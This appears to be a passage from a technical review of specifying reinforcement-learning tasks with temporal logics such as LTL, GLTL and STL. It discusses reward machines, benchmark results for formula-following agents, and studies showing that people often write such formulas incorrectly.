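Ordinary automata are also easy to make deterministic. The new automaton tracks the set of states the old one could be in, and accepts if this set contains an accepting state at the end. This fails for Büchi automata because the set doesn't show whether one run keeps reaching accepting states or a different run reaches one each time. Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues (2026) add in *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* that every deterministic finite automaton has a unique smallest equivalent, which a program can find efficiently.

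If all episodes have the same fixed length, every formula is finitary, and the impossibility theorem for learning LTL no longer applies. Making traces finite without limiting their length is not enough. For example, if an episode in the mirror-image environments ends only when the agent leaves g, the agent still needs about 1/p samples to find out which action leads to the goal.

LTLf+ can again express requirements such as G F dock, because it applies LTLf formulas to the prefixes of an infinite trajectory. Weinhuber and colleagues give what they describe as the first translation from LTL into LTLf+. It puts the formula into a normal form, which can make it exponentially longer, and then translates each part in linear time. Programs can then use small finite automata for the parts. The objective is no easier to learn, because the translated formula is true of exactly the same trajectories.

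### Operators that expire at random

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) defines geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), in which trajectories have no fixed end but each temporal operator has a constant probability of expiring at every step. "Always φ" counts as true if it expires before φ has been false, and "eventually φ" counts as false if it expires before φ has been true.

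In the two-state environment, the agent leaves the safe state s0 with probability α at each step. The formula "always in s0" is true if the operator expires before the agent leaves. The probability V of this equals the discounted score for staying in s0, with γ = 1 − θ:

V = θ / (θ + α − θα)

| α | Plain G | θ = 0.01 | θ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
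| 0.01 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The jump at α = 0 is gone, so an agent can learn from imperfect estimates. Guarantees for discounted rewards require that the best policy in a sufficiently accurate model be nearly the best in the real environment. Littman and colleagues show that LTL lacks this property. By contrast, with θ = 0.01, an error of 0.0001 in the estimate of α changes V by less than 0.01. Yang and colleagues later proved that all GLTL objectives are PAC-learnable.

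GLTL also favors faster policies. Suppose the warehouse robot must avoid the wet patch until it reaches the shelf, with θ = 0.01. Under GLTL, a robot that goes straight there succeeds with probability 0.88, while one that moves out from the aisle only one time in a hundred, and otherwise returns to the dock, succeeds with probability 0.30. Under plain LTL, both succeed with probability 0.9.

The drawback is that θ can change which policy is best. For example, one policy might have a 0.1 risk of leaving s0 on the first transition and no risk afterwards, while another has a 0.001 risk on every transition. Under plain G, their satisfaction probabilities are 0.9 and 0. With θ = 0.01, they are 0.901 and 0.910, so the second policy ranks first even though it is certain to leave s0 eventually. With θ = 0.0001, the first policy ranks first again, as it does under plain G.

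Littman and colleagues present GLTL as independent of the environment, unlike rewards. In their main example, the task is to reach the goal without touching a bad state. One route passes through a bad state for a single step and then reaches the goal. The other avoids bad states with probability 1 − p but otherwise leaves the agent stuck in one forever, so it is the better route for every p below 1. With γ = 0.8, the total discounted penalty for being stuck is five times the penalty for a single step in a bad state. If p = 0.3, the second route's expected penalty is therefore 1.5 times the first's, and changing the size of the penalty cannot make the second route preferable. A GLTL formula ranks the second route higher because its automaton records whether the agent has already failed, so only the first bad state counts.

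A designer still needs a rough idea of how long the task takes. If the shelf were 1,000 steps away, even a robot that never made a mistake would succeed with a probability of only 0.00004 at θ = 0.01.

### Measuring the margin

Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces true-or-false labels with inequalities about measurements, such as "the distance to the wet patch is more than 0.5 m", and its temporal operators can have time limits. Its robustness score measures by how much a trajectory satisfies or violates a formula. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, give the usual definition:

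- The score of "x > b" is x − b, and the score of "x < b" is b − x.
- The score of ¬φ is minus the score of φ.
- The score of φ ∧ ψ is the smaller of the two scores, and that of φ ∨ ψ is the larger.
- The score of "always φ" is the minimum of φ's score over the time interval, and that of "eventually φ" is the maximum.
- For φ U ψ, take each step k in the interval and find the smaller of ψ's score at k and φ's lowest score up to k. The score of φ U ψ is the largest of these numbers.

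A positive score means that the trajectory satisfies the formula, and a negative score means that it doesn't.

Suppose that over steps 0 to 4 the robot must always stay more than 0.5 m from the wet patch and must at some point come within 1 m of the shelf. On one trajectory, the distances in metres are:

| Step | Distance to patch | Margin for patch | Distance to shelf | Margin for shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
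| 0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | −3.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The "always" part scores min(2.5, 1.5, 0.1, 1.0, 2.0) = 0.1. The "eventually" part scores max(−3.0, −2.0, −1.0, 0, 0.8) = 0.8. The whole formula scores min(0.1, 0.8) = 0.1, so the robot satisfies it with a margin of 10 cm.

Scores like this can rank any number of deterministic policies, which LTL cannot do in a deterministic environment. A robot that passes 1 m from the patch scores higher than this one, and a robot that passes 0.4 m away scores lower.

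But the value at a single step determines the score. If the robot passes 0.4 m from the patch at step 2 but otherwise moves as before, it scores −0.1. A robot that stays 0.4 m from the patch at every step and never gets closer to the shelf than 1.05 m also scores −0.1. The first robot reached the shelf and made one small mistake, while the second failed both parts of the task. An agent that learns from this score gets no credit for reaching the shelf until it has corrected its closest approach to the patch.

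The score also depends on the choice of units. If the designer measured the distance to the patch in centimetres and the distance to the shelf in metres, the two margins would be 10 and 0.8, and the shelf margin would determine the score.

Maximising the average score can also conflict with maximising the satisfaction probability. Suppose one policy always scores 0.1, while another scores 2 in a fifth of episodes and −0.1 in the rest. The second policy has the higher average, 0.32, but violates the formula in 80% of episodes. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, therefore maximise the satisfaction probability and use average robustness only to evaluate the results.

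### Turning graded formulas into step rewards

A robustness score depends on the whole trajectory, but most learning algorithms are designed for a reward that depends only on the latest transition. Adding every recent measurement to the state solves this, but the state becomes very large if the formula covers a long period. Three recent papers use automata or similar machines to store less.

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues let a designer write a reward machine by hand and use short STL formulas to trigger its transitions. While an episode is running, the program calculates an interval that must contain the final score. After step 1 in the table, for example, the margin for the patch can't end above 1.5, and the margin for the shelf can't end below −2.0. For a long formula, the interval isn't very informative until near the end, so they advise against using long formulas for step-by-step rewards.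 They demonstrated the method on a grid world, a cart-pole task and a highway simulator.

Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai instead build the machine automatically from the formula. For example, if the robot must reach the dock within 10 seconds of every call, each call starts a copy of part of the automaton with its own clock. The agent stores the current states and clock readings of these copies instead of the full history. The reward comes from the automaton's acceptance condition, and any policy with the maximum total reward of 1 satisfies the formula with probability one. To take margins into account, the method adds imaginary random errors to the measurements, so that a larger margin makes success more likely. In simulations, it achieved higher satisfaction rates and robustness scores than existing methods that use robustness as the reward, although robustness was not its main objective.

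*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a version of LTLf in which every label has a value between 0 and 1. Its quantitative reward monitor stores running minima and maxima and gives the formula's current value as the reward at every step, whereas a Boolean monitor gives a reward only when its automaton accepts. If a safety formula fails, the quantitative monitor gives a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the episode. Across the paper's test environments, it did at least as well as the Boolean monitor on task completion and learning speed, and better in some.

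Frequent rewards can change the task, however, because the agent maximises their sum. Suppose the reward at each step is the value of "eventually at the shelf", which is 0.8 when the robot is nearby and 1 when it is at the shelf. Over ten steps, a robot that stays nearby without ever reaching the shelf collects 8. One that scores 0 for four steps, reaches the shelf on the fifth and stays there collects only 6.

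### Maximising a reward under a formula

A designer can also keep the formula as it is and use a separate reward for preferences such as speed or low energy use. This requires a rule for combining the two. Suppose a robot can choose among three policies:

| Policy | Satisfaction probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.95 | 10 |
| Normal | 0.90 | 50 |
| Fast | 0.70 | 80 |

If the rule is to maximise reward among the policies with the highest satisfaction probability, the robot must choose the careful policy, because no amount of reward can make up for even a tiny loss of probability. If the rule is to maximise reward subject to a minimum satisfaction probability, the robot chooses the normal policy when the minimum is 0.9 and the fast policy when it is 0.7.

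Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, adopt the first rule. Because an agent can't observe infinite trajectories, they replace the satisfaction probability with the value V under eventual discounting, which counts accepting visits and discounts only at those visits. The agent then maximises

R + λV

where R is the expected discounted reward and λ is a weight. If rewards lie between Rmin and Rmax, two policies' values of R can differ by at most (Rmax − Rmin)/(1 − γ). Suppose also that every policy with less than the best V falls short of it by more than ε. Then the formula always takes priority if

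λ > (Rmax − Rmin) / (ε(1 − γ))

λ has to be above 10,000 when rewards are between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01. The gap ε is usually unknown, and there may be no gap if policies can come arbitrarily close to the best V without reaching it. In practice, Shah and colleagues choose λ by trial and error.

An agent trained this way may also never discover how to satisfy the formula. If it has to visit red, green and yellow regions before it first reaches an accepting state, it may settle for the ordinary reward long before it does so. Cycle Experience Replay (CyclER) rewards partial progress. It lists the paths through the automaton that lead to an accepting state, and after each episode it checks how far the agent got along each one. Each new transition along a path with m transitions gives a reward of 1/m, and the agent receives the rewards for the path with the highest total.

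For example, suppose the agent visits red and then green but not yellow. One path requires all three regions at once and gives the agent nothing. Another requires red first, then green and yellow together, and gives 1/2. A third requires red, green and yellow one at a time and gives 2/3, so CyclER uses that path. The agent can't earn the same reward again until it reaches an accepting state, so it can't collect rewards by going back and forth between two regions.

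CyclER can also use robustness to reward the agent for getting closer to the next transition on the path. This reward doesn't depend on the rest of the formula, so a bad margin elsewhere can't cancel it out.

Shah and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with continuous movement, each with an extra reward separate from the one for satisfying the formula. In FlatWorld, a point had to keep visiting three coloured regions and avoid a fourth. In Zones, a simulated robot had to keep visiting four regions. In Buttons, the robot had to keep pressing two buttons while avoiding moving obstacles. The table gives the average number of accepting visits per trajectory, followed by the average extra reward.

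| Training method | FlatWorld | Zones | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER with extra reward | 2.0; 45.3 | 1.8; −27.8 | 2.6; 30.4 |
| Eventual discounting with extra reward | 0.0; 103.4 | 0.0; −3.8 | 0.0; 118.8 |
| Eventual discounting, formula only | 0.8; 30.8 | 0.0; −2.7 | 0.6; 13.2 |

The agents in the second row reused experience as Voloshin and colleagues' method does, but ignored the formula and collected the extra reward. Two methods based on robustness scores also made no accepting visits in Zones or Buttons. The weight λ also affected the results. In FlatWorld, CyclER made no accepting visits at λ = 100, but averaged 2.0 at λ = 300 and 2.1 at λ = 400, while the extra reward fell from 62.7 to 37.2 and 34.3.

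These results show that rewarding partial progress can help a great deal, but not that the agents maximized the probability of satisfaction, which the formulation requires. About two accepting visits in a finite run are also weak evidence that an agent would keep making such visits forever.

Lin, Yüksel and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching*, use a threshold instead, and want every training episode to meet it, including the first. Their formulas have time limits, such as "reach the pickup point within 20 steps". Before each episode, the agent chooses between a cautious policy, designed to satisfy the formula, and a learner that only maximises reward. It chooses the cautious policy with probability

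min(1, required probability / lower bound)

where the lower bound is a cautious estimate of how often the cautious policy succeeds, based on its results so far.

Suppose the required probability is 0.7 and the cautious policy has succeeded in 95 of 100 episodes. The lower bound on its success rate is 0.86 at the 99% confidence level, so the agent uses the cautious policy in 81% of episodes. If the cautious policy's true success rate is at least 0.86, the overall success rate is at least 0.7, even if the reward learner always violates the formula.

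The guarantee holds only if the agent knows which transitions are possible and which are very likely, and if the cautious policy meets the threshold from every starting state. Lin and colleagues give two ways to check the second condition in advance, a quick formula and a slower calculation. For one starting point in a test task, the formula guaranteed a success probability of at least 0.359, while the calculation guaranteed at least 0.798.

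In a test of policy-switching on an 8 × 8 grid, a robot had 62 steps to pick up an item, deliver it and return to base. An earlier method that removes risky actions satisfied the formula more often than required. Policy-switching kept the success rate close to the threshold and collected more reward.

The threshold applies to the average over the agent's random choice of policy, so it gives no protection in the episodes that the reward learner controls. This may be acceptable for deliveries, where a failure means a late parcel. But if the formula is "never enter the hazard", the robot in the example acts without the protection of its cautious policy in about one episode in five.

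## How well do trained agents satisfy LTL tasks?

Most of the methods described so far train an agent for one formula, so the agent must be retrained if the formula changes. Since about 2021, researchers have also trained agents that receive the formula as an input, together with their observations, and must satisfy formulas they have never seen. In simulators, the best of these agents complete more than 90% of tasks that require several steps in order. The same agents can do much worse with a different robot, or when a later part of the task restricts how they should do an earlier part.

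### How a network reads a formula

ZoneEnv is a common test for these agents. A simulated robot drives around a walled area with coloured zones, which are in new places in every episode. For each colour, its sensors measure the distance to the nearest zone in many directions. One of the test formulas is

¬(magenta ∨ yellow) U (blue ∧ F green)

The robot must reach blue without first touching magenta or yellow, and then reach green. After reaching blue, it may touch any colour.

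The right action depends on whether the robot has already visited blue, which its sensors don't show. Every design therefore tracks progress outside the neural network and gives the network a description of what remains to be done.

**LTL2Action** (Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2021) rewrites the formula after each step, much as the automaton construction of Sickert and colleagues does. The formula stays the same until the robot touches a relevant zone. It becomes "F green" at blue and "false" at magenta or yellow. "F green" then becomes "true" at green. The network reads the current formula as a tree of operators. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) point out two drawbacks in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*. The network has to learn from experience what the temporal operators mean, and the method can't learn tasks such as G F blue. Rewriting never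 turns that formula into "true", so the agent never gets a positive reward.

**DeepLTL**, by Jackermeier and Abate (2025), translates the formula into a Büchi automaton and searches for paths that lead to an accepting cycle. Each path becomes a list of subgoals. For the example, the list is:

1. Reach blue and avoid magenta and yellow.
2. Reach green.

The network receives the whole list, and the first item is removed once the robot has achieved it. If the automaton has several paths, the agent follows the one with the highest estimated value.

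**GenZ-LTL** (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025, *One Subgoal at a Time*) gives the network only the current subgoal and simplifies the robot's observations. The network gets one set of distances to the colour it must reach and another to the nearest thing it must avoid in each direction. If the robot must avoid magenta and yellow, and they are 3 m and 1.2 m away in some direction, the second set contains 1.2 m for that direction. Once the robot has been to blue, the first set contains the distances to green, and there is nothing to avoid. The network therefore learns to reach and avoid things without learning any colours.

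GenZ-LTL also treats forbidden zones differently from the other agents, which can accept a higher risk of violation for a better chance of reaching the goal. GenZ-LTL estimates the worst violation to expect from each situation and trains the policy to prevent it wherever a safe route exists.

**StructLTL**, Jackermeier and colleagues' method, goes back to the full list of subgoals but writes each one as a short Boolean formula. This matters when many propositions can be true at once. Suppose the propositions are a, b, c and d, and the agent needs a true and c false. DeepLTL's input lists the four combinations that qualify: a alone, a with b, a with d, and a with both. StructLTL's input is "a ∧ ¬c", which an algorithm from circuit design finds automatically. The network can then use what it has learned about a and c separately. An attention mechanism also lets later subgoals influence how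 the network represents the current one.

### Results with a simple robot

Guo and colleagues compared GenZ-LTL with four earlier methods: LTL2Action; DeepLTL; GCRL-LTL, which chooses a path through the automaton by graph search; and RAD-embeddings, which trains a separate network to summarise automata. They trained each method for 15 million steps. The tests used ZoneEnv with a simple wheeled or sliding "Point" robot, and LetterWorld, a 7 × 7 grid with 12 letters that each appear in two random cells. Each environment had eight test formulas, four from the DeepLTL paper and four new ones with longer sequences and more things to avoid. The table gives average success rates over five training runs, with 100 episodes per formula in each run.

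| Method | LetterWorld, earlier formulas | LetterWorld, new formulas | ZoneEnv, earlier formulas | ZoneEnv, new formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 62% | 24% | 57% | 12% |
| GCRL-LTL | 87% | 65% | 88% | 70% |
| RAD-embeddings | 90% | 82% | 94% | 70% |
| DeepLTL | 87% | 76% | 91% | 87% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 95% | 99% | 98% |

On the example formula, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 97% of episodes and violated the formula in 2%. DeepLTL succeeded in 88% and violated it in 9%, and LTL2Action succeeded in 39% and violated it in 38%.

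How an agent chooses actions during a test can change its success and violation rates. Guo and colleagues used the average of the policy's possible actions. When they instead let DeepLTL choose at random in LetterWorld, as its original paper had done, it both succeeded and violated the formulas more often.

Because GenZ-LTL doesn't learn colours, it can also handle new ones. With ten colours, its success rate on formulas with several subgoals was 93%, compared with 96% with the original four. This works only if the robot senses the new colours the same way as the old ones. If a formula referred to the robot's speed, for example, the agent would need more training.

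Another test used the formula ¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta) in layouts where no blue zone overlapped a green one. Agents usually tried to reach blue and green together first, because those zones were closer, and the earlier methods got stuck there. GenZ-LTL limits the time for each subgoal, based on the longest time a subgoal took at the end of training. When that time ran out, it switched to magenta.

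### The same formulas with a four-legged robot

Guo and colleagues found a much wider gap between GenZ-LTL and DeepLTL when they replaced the Point with the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. On the four earlier ZoneEnv formulas, which include the example, GenZ-LTL succeeded 95% of the time and DeepLTL 9%. On the four new formulas, the rates were 93% and 0%. The formulas themselves were not the difficulty, since DeepLTL had succeeded with the Point 91% of the time on the earlier formulas and 87% on the new ones. The table compares the two robots on the earlier formulas.

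| Formula | DeepLTL, Point | DeepLTL, Ant | GenZ-LTL, Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| (F blue) ∧ (¬blue U (green ∧ F yellow)) | 89% | 0% | 97% |
| ¬(magenta ∨ yellow) U (blue ∧ F green) | 88% | 3% | 91% |
| ¬green U ((blue ∨ magenta) ∧ (¬green U yellow)) | 91% | 7% | 95% |
| (green ∨ blue → (¬yellow U magenta)) U yellow | 97% | 24% | 98% |

The Point has two controls, while the Ant has eight, one for each joint in its legs. The Ant also has 40 measurements of its own body, compared with the Point's 12. An episode ends at once if the Ant falls headfirst. DeepLTL receives only a negative reward for a fall, whereas GenZ-LTL treats falling as another thing to avoid. Guo and colleagues think this kept DeepLTL from learning to walk properly. The other figures fit this explanation. On the earlier formulas, DeepLTL committed a violation in only 23% of episodes, so in about two thirds of them it neither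 satisfied nor violated the formula.

The test therefore shows that GenZ-LTL's training works much better for a robot that can fall over, but it gives little evidence about which agent interprets formulas better. Guo and colleagues also kept the networks as small as those they used for the Point robot, which they acknowledge may have lowered performance.

### When the next subgoal is not enough

An agent that sees only its current subgoal can make the next one impossible. Jackermeier and colleagues tested this in a version of ZoneEnv where all green zones disappear for the rest of the episode once the robot enters a purple zone. If the task is to reach a blue or purple zone and then a green one, a robot that heads for the nearest suitable zone will sometimes choose purple and have no green zone left to reach.

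They also built a simulated warehouse in which a robot carries crates and vases between regions. Several propositions are often true at once, such as "carrying a crate" and "in region B". One task is to pick up a crate and put it down in region B without putting it down on the way.

GenZ-LTL's simplified observations don't work in the warehouse, so the researchers also tested a version without them. These are the average success rates for three groups of tasks:

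| Method | ZoneEnv, five ordinary tasks | ZoneEnv, three look-ahead tasks | Warehouse, ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59% | 33% | 41% |
| DeepLTL | 92% | 85% | 77% |
| GenZ-LTL without simplified observations | 91% | 54% | 75% |
| GenZ-LTL | 96% | 55% | not applicable |
| StructLTL | 96% | 93% | 93% |

On the look-ahead tasks, both versions of GenZ-LTL succeeded only about half the time, while the two agents that see the whole list did far better. On the ordinary tasks, GenZ-LTL's lead over DeepLTL disappeared without the simplified observations. GenZ-LTL's one advantage over StructLTL in ZoneEnv was speed. On the first ordinary task, for example, its successful runs averaged 179 steps, compared with 222 for StructLTL.

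The warehouse results also show the benefit of Boolean formulas. On the crate task, StructLTL succeeded 95% of the time, DeepLTL 67% and GenZ-LTL 6%. In another test, the agents trained on subgoals with at most two conditions joined by "and", then had to achieve three at once. Success rates on the six tasks ranged from 77% to 97% for StructLTL, 45% to 77% for GenZ-LTL, and 4% to 78% for DeepLTL. Some of these figures are uncertain because success varied a lot between training runs.

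In both papers, the researchers' own method did best overall. Two of StructLTL's developers had also developed DeepLTL. Each team designed tests that suit its method, although the weaknesses those tests expose are real.

### Longer formulas than in training

*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) offers a shared benchmark for such agents. It has 19 variants of LetterWorld, ZoneEnv and a simulated robot arm, with different robots, sensors, and fixed or moving zones. GenZ-LTL, developed by the same group, performs best on most measures.

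One of the benchmark's main purposes is to test how well agents handle formulas unlike those in training. In ZoneEnv, familiar formulas have two or three subgoals, while unfamiliar ones typically have five. Longer tasks offer more chances to fail, so success rates would fall even if the agents handled both kinds equally well. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of that effect. It assumes that all subgoals are equally hard and independent, with an average of 2.6 in familiar formulas and five in unfamiliar ones.

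| Method | Familiar formulas | Unfamiliar formulas | Expected from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 58% | 4% | 35% |
| GCRL-LTL | 85% | 63% | 73% |
| RAD-embeddings | 92% | 69% | 85% |
| DeepLTL | 84% | 71% | 72% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 96% | 96% |

For DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL, length alone could explain the whole drop. LTL2Action did far worse than the estimate, which suggests that its network could not interpret the longer formulas. RAD-embeddings and GCRL-LTL also did worse than the estimate, but some of their runs probably ran out of time, since their successful runs took more than 700 of the 1,000 available steps on average.

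There is a clearer sign that agents struggle with unfamiliar formulas. In LetterWorld, the success rates of LTL2Action and DeepLTL tended to fall as the number of alternatives in a task rose. Adding alternatives can't make a task harder, since an agent told to "reach a or b" can ignore b and just reach a.

The benchmark also includes teams of robots. Guo and colleagues took policies trained for one robot and had a central program divide the task among several. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 80% of episodes when each robot had its own task and in 69% when the robots had to visit zones together, compared with 63% and 51% for DeepLTL. The simulation ignored collisions. The robots couldn't communicate, so they couldn't wait for one another when a task required it.

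### Getting a first reward

The simplest reward for satisfying a formula is a single number at the end of the episode, but an untrained agent may never receive it. If a robot moving at random has a one-in-ten chance of reaching each correct zone before a wrong one, it would complete five subgoals in a row about once in 100,000 attempts and learn almost nothing from the others.

GenZ-LTL avoids this problem by training on one subgoal at a time, so in this example a tenth of the early attempts would earn a reward. DeepLTL and StructLTL use a curriculum of subgoal lists that gradually get harder. StructLTL trained on lists of at most two subgoals. Jackermeier and colleagues still report high success rates on chains of up to 12 subgoals, although the rates fell as the chains grew longer. They also added a curriculum to LTL2Action because it learned better with one.

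Methods that train for a single formula can reward progress through its automaton, as Cycle Experience Replay does. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) reports that Automaton Constrained Q-Learning (Manganaris and colleagues, 2025) also uses the automaton to give more frequent rewards. The actor-predictor method works without an automaton, so it needs another way to learn as much as possible from rare successes.

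### Learning without an automaton

The Actor-Predictor method has two networks. The predictor takes the episode so far as input and estimates the probability that the agent will satisfy the formula. The actor chooses actions based on the current state and the predictor's internal features, which are the numbers the predictor uses to calculate its estimate. If the robot must visit yellow because it has visited orange, its chance of success depends on the visit to orange, so keeping a record of that visit helps the predictor estimate the probability accurately. Training requires only a label for each trajectory that records whether it satisfied the formula.

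Brozovich and colleagues prove that the actor can be optimal if the predictor is accurate and different automaton states always have clearly different chances of success. The second condition is hard to meet. For example, a robot halfway between red and blue with one of them left to visit may have the same chance of success whichever one remains, even though it should go in a different direction in each case. At the start of training, when the agent never succeeds, the chance is zero in every automaton state. But the condition isn't necessary, because the predictor's features can contain more information than its estimate of success. In two tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, a simple classifier could recover the automaton state from the predictor's internal state more than 99% of the time.

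In one of these tasks, the robot had to keep visiting blue and purple landmarks, go to yellow after any visit to orange, and avoid a red landmark and a second robot. The agent chose only the robot's speed and direction, and a separate pretrained controller moved its legs. Actor-Predictor earned an average reward of 0.091. Cycle Experience Replay earned 0.072 and Voloshin and colleagues' method earned 0.057, although both had access to the automaton. Actor-Predictor learned the most slowly. The paper gives rewards instead of success rates, so these results can't be compared with the percentages above.

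The other main test is a task that no finite automaton can describe in full. On a 10 × 10 grid, the agent must run one errand n times and then a second errand exactly n times, while avoiding a forbidden cell. The reward is n. An automaton would have to count the first errands, and n has no upper limit, so no finite number of states is enough.

Actor-Predictor reached n = 9 in four of five training runs and stopped at n = 1 in the fifth. Cycle Experience Replay reached only n = 2, although its 137-state automaton could count to 15. Two standard algorithms without a predictor got no further than n = 1.

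But every episode lasted 400 steps and each errand takes at least 18, so n could never exceed 11. The automaton that counted to 15 was therefore large enough for every possible episode. The experiment shows that Actor-Predictor can learn to count without anyone building the automaton, but not that it can count without limit.

Much of the method's success came from replacing each reward R with exp(βR) before comparing the trajectories in a batch. With β = 1, a trajectory that reaches n = 2 counts 2.7 times as much as one that reaches n = 1, and training got stuck at n = 1. With β = 10, it counts about 22,000 times as much, so a single lucky trajectory can change the policy.

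### What finite episodes can show

These experiments do not measure the objective defined earlier, which is the probability that an infinite trajectory satisfies the formula. How much this matters depends on the formula.

The example formula is a guarantee formula, so a success within 1,000 steps is final. Touching magenta or yellow too early is also a permanent failure. Only episodes that end with neither result are undecided. Apart from sampling error, the satisfaction probability is therefore at least the success rate and at most 100% minus the violation rate. For GenZ-LTL with the Point robot, the range is 97% to 98%. For LTL2Action, it is 39% to 62%.

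The training objective is slightly different again because it discounts later rewards. In ZoneEnv, Guo and colleagues used a discount of 0.998, so a reward after 250 steps is worth 61% of an immediate one. An agent may therefore accept a little more risk to finish sooner.

No finite episode can settle a formula such as

G F blue ∧ G F green ∧ G ¬(yellow ∨ magenta)

Guo and colleagues ran the Point robot on this formula in episodes of 10,000 steps. GenZ-LTL touched a forbidden zone in 7% of episodes and visited both blue and green about 55 times in the others. DeepLTL touched a forbidden zone in 39% of episodes and visited both colors about 30 times in the others.

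The 7% violation rate is consistent with very different satisfaction probabilities. If the risk is the same at every step, the robot has a 48% chance of avoiding the forbidden zones for 100,000 steps, a 0.07% chance of avoiding them for a million, and no chance of avoiding them forever, so its satisfaction probability is zero. If instead all the failures come from a few awkward layouts and the rest carry no risk, the satisfaction probability could be as high as 93%. Recording when the violations happen would help distinguish the two cases, because a constant risk produces them throughout the episode.

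An agent can also have a low violation rate but achieve very little. In one SpecRLBench robot-arm test, the gripper had to reach the yellow region, stay there forever, and avoid three other regions. With GenZ-LTL, the gripper never touched a forbidden region, but it averaged only one accepting visit per episode. A gripper that stayed in the yellow region would have had one at every step.

All of these results come from simulators, where the program has exact data on which zone the robot is in. Guo and colleagues describe the coloured zones as relatively abstract and call for environments closer to real applications. A physical robot would have to infer from its sensors whether "blue" is true, and any mistake would affect its actions and its record of which subgoals it has achieved.

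## Do people and language models write the formulas they mean?

If a designer writes the wrong formula, better training makes the agent better at the wrong task. Part of LTL's appeal is the belief that people can write and check formulas more reliably than rewards, but researchers have rarely tested this. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched the literature from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 papers claiming that people can readily interpret temporal logic specifications. None of the 25 reported an experiment in which anyone but the paper's own authors tried to interpret them.

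### Reading and writing formulas

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began their study after two of them heard a roboticist give a talk on planning with LTL. The talk's introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The team surveyed students in a logic course at a US university and 29 researchers who had used LTL, most of them in formal methods. Participants translated short formulas into English, translated English sentences into formulas, and decided whether given trajectories satisfied formulas.

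In a second study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues asked four more groups similar questions. Three groups already knew LTL and answered questions about both LTL and LTLf, the version for finite traces. The fourth group, beginners in an engineering class, took one test before a lecture on LTL and a harder one after it.

| Group | People | Wrong English descriptions | Wrong formulas |
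|---|---|---|---|
| First study: logic students, 2021 | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| First study: researchers | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| First study: logic students, 2022 | 11 | 24% | 47% |
| Second study: students on an LTLf course, 2023 | 22 | 16% | 21% |
| Second study: students on an LTLf course, 2024 | 18 | 16% | 25% |
| Second study: attendees of an LTLf symposium | 24 | 20% | 34% |
| Second study: engineering students before a lecture on LTL | 31 | 48% | 66% |
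| Second study: engineering students after the lecture | 24 | 39% | 63% |

The questions varied between groups, so small differences between rows mean little. But every group made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them, and designers have to write them. Even people who work with temporal logic wrote about three in ten formulas incorrectly.

The symposium attendees did worse than the students on the LTLf course, probably because the students had just had lectures on the subject and did the questions as homework. Most of the attendees had 15 minutes and no explanation of LTLf. Training seems to help. In 2023, the LTLf students also took the test from the first study and answered 92% of it correctly, though they had chosen a specialised course.

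None of the participants worked with a real system, and the students in the first study could check only the syntax of their formulas. A debugger that displays example trajectories might have helped them catch some errors. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, a 2024 paper that describes dangerous driving situations in signal temporal logic (STL), reports that its authors found such a debugger useful even though they had backgrounds in logic.

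### Two typical errors

The most common error in writing was to leave out a G. Another frequent one concerned F. Here is an example of each:

| English sentence | Wrong formula | Right formula | Trajectory that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever the red light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after that. | red → (X ¬red ∧ X X red) | G(red → (X ¬red ∧ X X red)) | on, off, on, on, on, … |
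| The red light is on at exactly one step, not necessarily the first. | F(red ∧ X G ¬red) | ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red) | on, off, on, off, off, … |

Both trajectories satisfy the wrong formula and violate the right one. In the first row, the wrong formula constrains only steps 0 to 2, where the light behaves correctly. The light is on at step 2, so it should be off at step 3, but it stays on.

In the second row, the person who writes F(red ∧ X G ¬red) seems to assume that F refers to the first step at which the light is on. The formula is true if any step satisfies the part in parentheses. Step 2 does, because the light is on then and stays off afterwards, so the earlier flash at step 0 makes no difference. If a designer made this mistake when requiring an agent to enter a laboratory exactly once, the agent could enter a thousand times, as long as it eventually left for good. Twelve students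 in 2021, three students in 2022 and at least two researchers made this error. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

People had trouble with "until" as well. About half the students in 2021 and nine of the eleven in 2022 showed signs of confusing U with weak until, which doesn't require its second part to come true. Others believed the first part must become false when the second becomes true. The English word "until" makes both mistakes easy. "The motor is on until the robot arrives" suggests the motor then stops, but "on U arrived" allows it to keep running.

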